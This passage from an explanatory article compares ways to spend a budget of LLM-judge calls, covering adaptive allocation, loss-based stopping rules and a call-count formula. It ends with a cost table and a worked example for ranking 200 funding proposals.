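With 50,000 calls, the method had a smaller worst error than equal allocation in all eight combinations of model and quality. For GPT-4.1 nano's helpfulness scores, its worst error was 0.265, compared with 0.413 for equal allocation, which still had an error of 0.291 with 100,000 calls. The researchers conclude that the method needs about half as many calls as equal allocation, which was true in four of the eight combinations. In the other four, equal allocation with 100,000 calls had the smaller error.

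The initial round took 20,164 calls, or about 20 per item, so the method doesn't help someone who plans to score each item five times. It also estimates only the judge's average score, so it doesn't remove any bias the judge has. *Instance-Optimal Estimation with Multiple LLM Judges on a Budget* (2026) extends the idea to several judges with different prices and noise levels.

### When to stop asking

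The simplest rule is to stop once the estimates are precise enough. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) describes this approach for evaluating language models, where the model is asked questions until the interval around an estimate is narrow enough. But a user who has to choose one item doesn't need precise estimates for items that have no real chance of being chosen.

Calvo Pascual and Mazurek's stopping rule depends instead on how much value would be lost by choosing the wrong item. The user sets a tolerance, such as 5% of the best item's value. After each answer, the method refits the scores and calculates, for each rival, the chance that choosing the current leader over it would lose more than the tolerance. It stops when these chances add up to 10% or less. Otherwise, it compares the leader with the highest-ranked rival that the leader hasn't yet been compared with.

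Suppose the leader seems 10% better than its closest rival, with a standard error of 11%, and all other rivals are far behind. There is a nearly 20% chance that the rival is actually better, so a user who insists on the very best item needs more comparisons. A user who can tolerate a 5% loss can stop, because the chance that the rival is more than 5% better is only about 9%.

In simulations with 11 and 15 items, the method started with one comparison per item and could add up to two more per item. The stopping rule saved 11% to 36% of those additional comparisons on average. It ended 28% to 70% of runs early, depending on the noise and the number of items. In at most 9.5% of the runs that ended early, the chosen item was more than 5% worse than the best. That share rose to 17–18% in the noisiest setting when the rule started with too low an estimate of the noise. The rule also assumes that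 errors are random, so a judge with a steady bias could cause it to stop early at the wrong item.

A user can also weigh the possible loss directly against the price of a call. *Balancing Performance and Costs in Best Arm Identification* (2025) does this for choosing between two items by scoring each repeatedly. If the gap Δ were known, each item would get

(4σ² / Δ²) × ln(Δ³ / (8σ²c))

calls, rounded up, or none if the result is negative. Here σ² is the noise variance and c is the price of a call in the same units as the loss. With noise of 10 points and a price of 0.01 points, a gap of 3 points justifies 55 calls per item, a gap of 5 justifies 44, and a gap of 20 only 7. Below 2 points, the formula gives zero, so the user should toss a coin. Real users don't know the gap in advance and have to estimate it as the answers come in.

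### A plan for 200 proposals

The table applies these ideas to 200 proposals, with the Fable 5.2 prices from the earlier example and each pair shown in one order.

| Method | Calls | Cost | Goal it can serve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knockout | 199 | $3.18 | One good winner |
| Score once | 200 | $2.40 | A generous shortlist |
| Score five times | 1,000 | $12.00 | The top 20, or a pass mark if the user has checked the scores against known quality |
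| 5N random comparisons, ten per proposal | 1,000 | $16.00 | The top 20, a rough full ranking or rough distances |
| Sort with no wrong answers | At least 1,246 | At least $19.94 | A full order from a very consistent judge |
| All pairs | 19,900 | $318.40 | Precise distances on the judge's own scale, or a check for cycles |

Suppose the user wants to fund 20 proposals, and true quality varies across proposals with a standard deviation of 10 points. The judge is the more biased of the two above, with a bias of 7.5 points and noise of 10 points in each score or comparison. By a rough calculation, scoring each proposal once recovers about 62% of the possible gain, and scoring each five times recovers 75%. Ten comparisons per proposal recover a little over 70%, and comparing all pairs recovers just under 80%.

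Scoring each proposal five times with the less biased judge would recover 86%. Those 1,000 calls would do better than 19,900 comparisons by the more biased judge, and would cost less even at ten times the price per call. If the scores often tie, scoring would do worse than this calculation suggests, and the ten comparisons per proposal could be a better use of 1,000 calls.

The knockout is enough if any excellent proposal will do. One wrong answer can eliminate the best of the 200, but the best proposal is most likely to lose to one that is nearly as good, and funding that one instead would make little difference.
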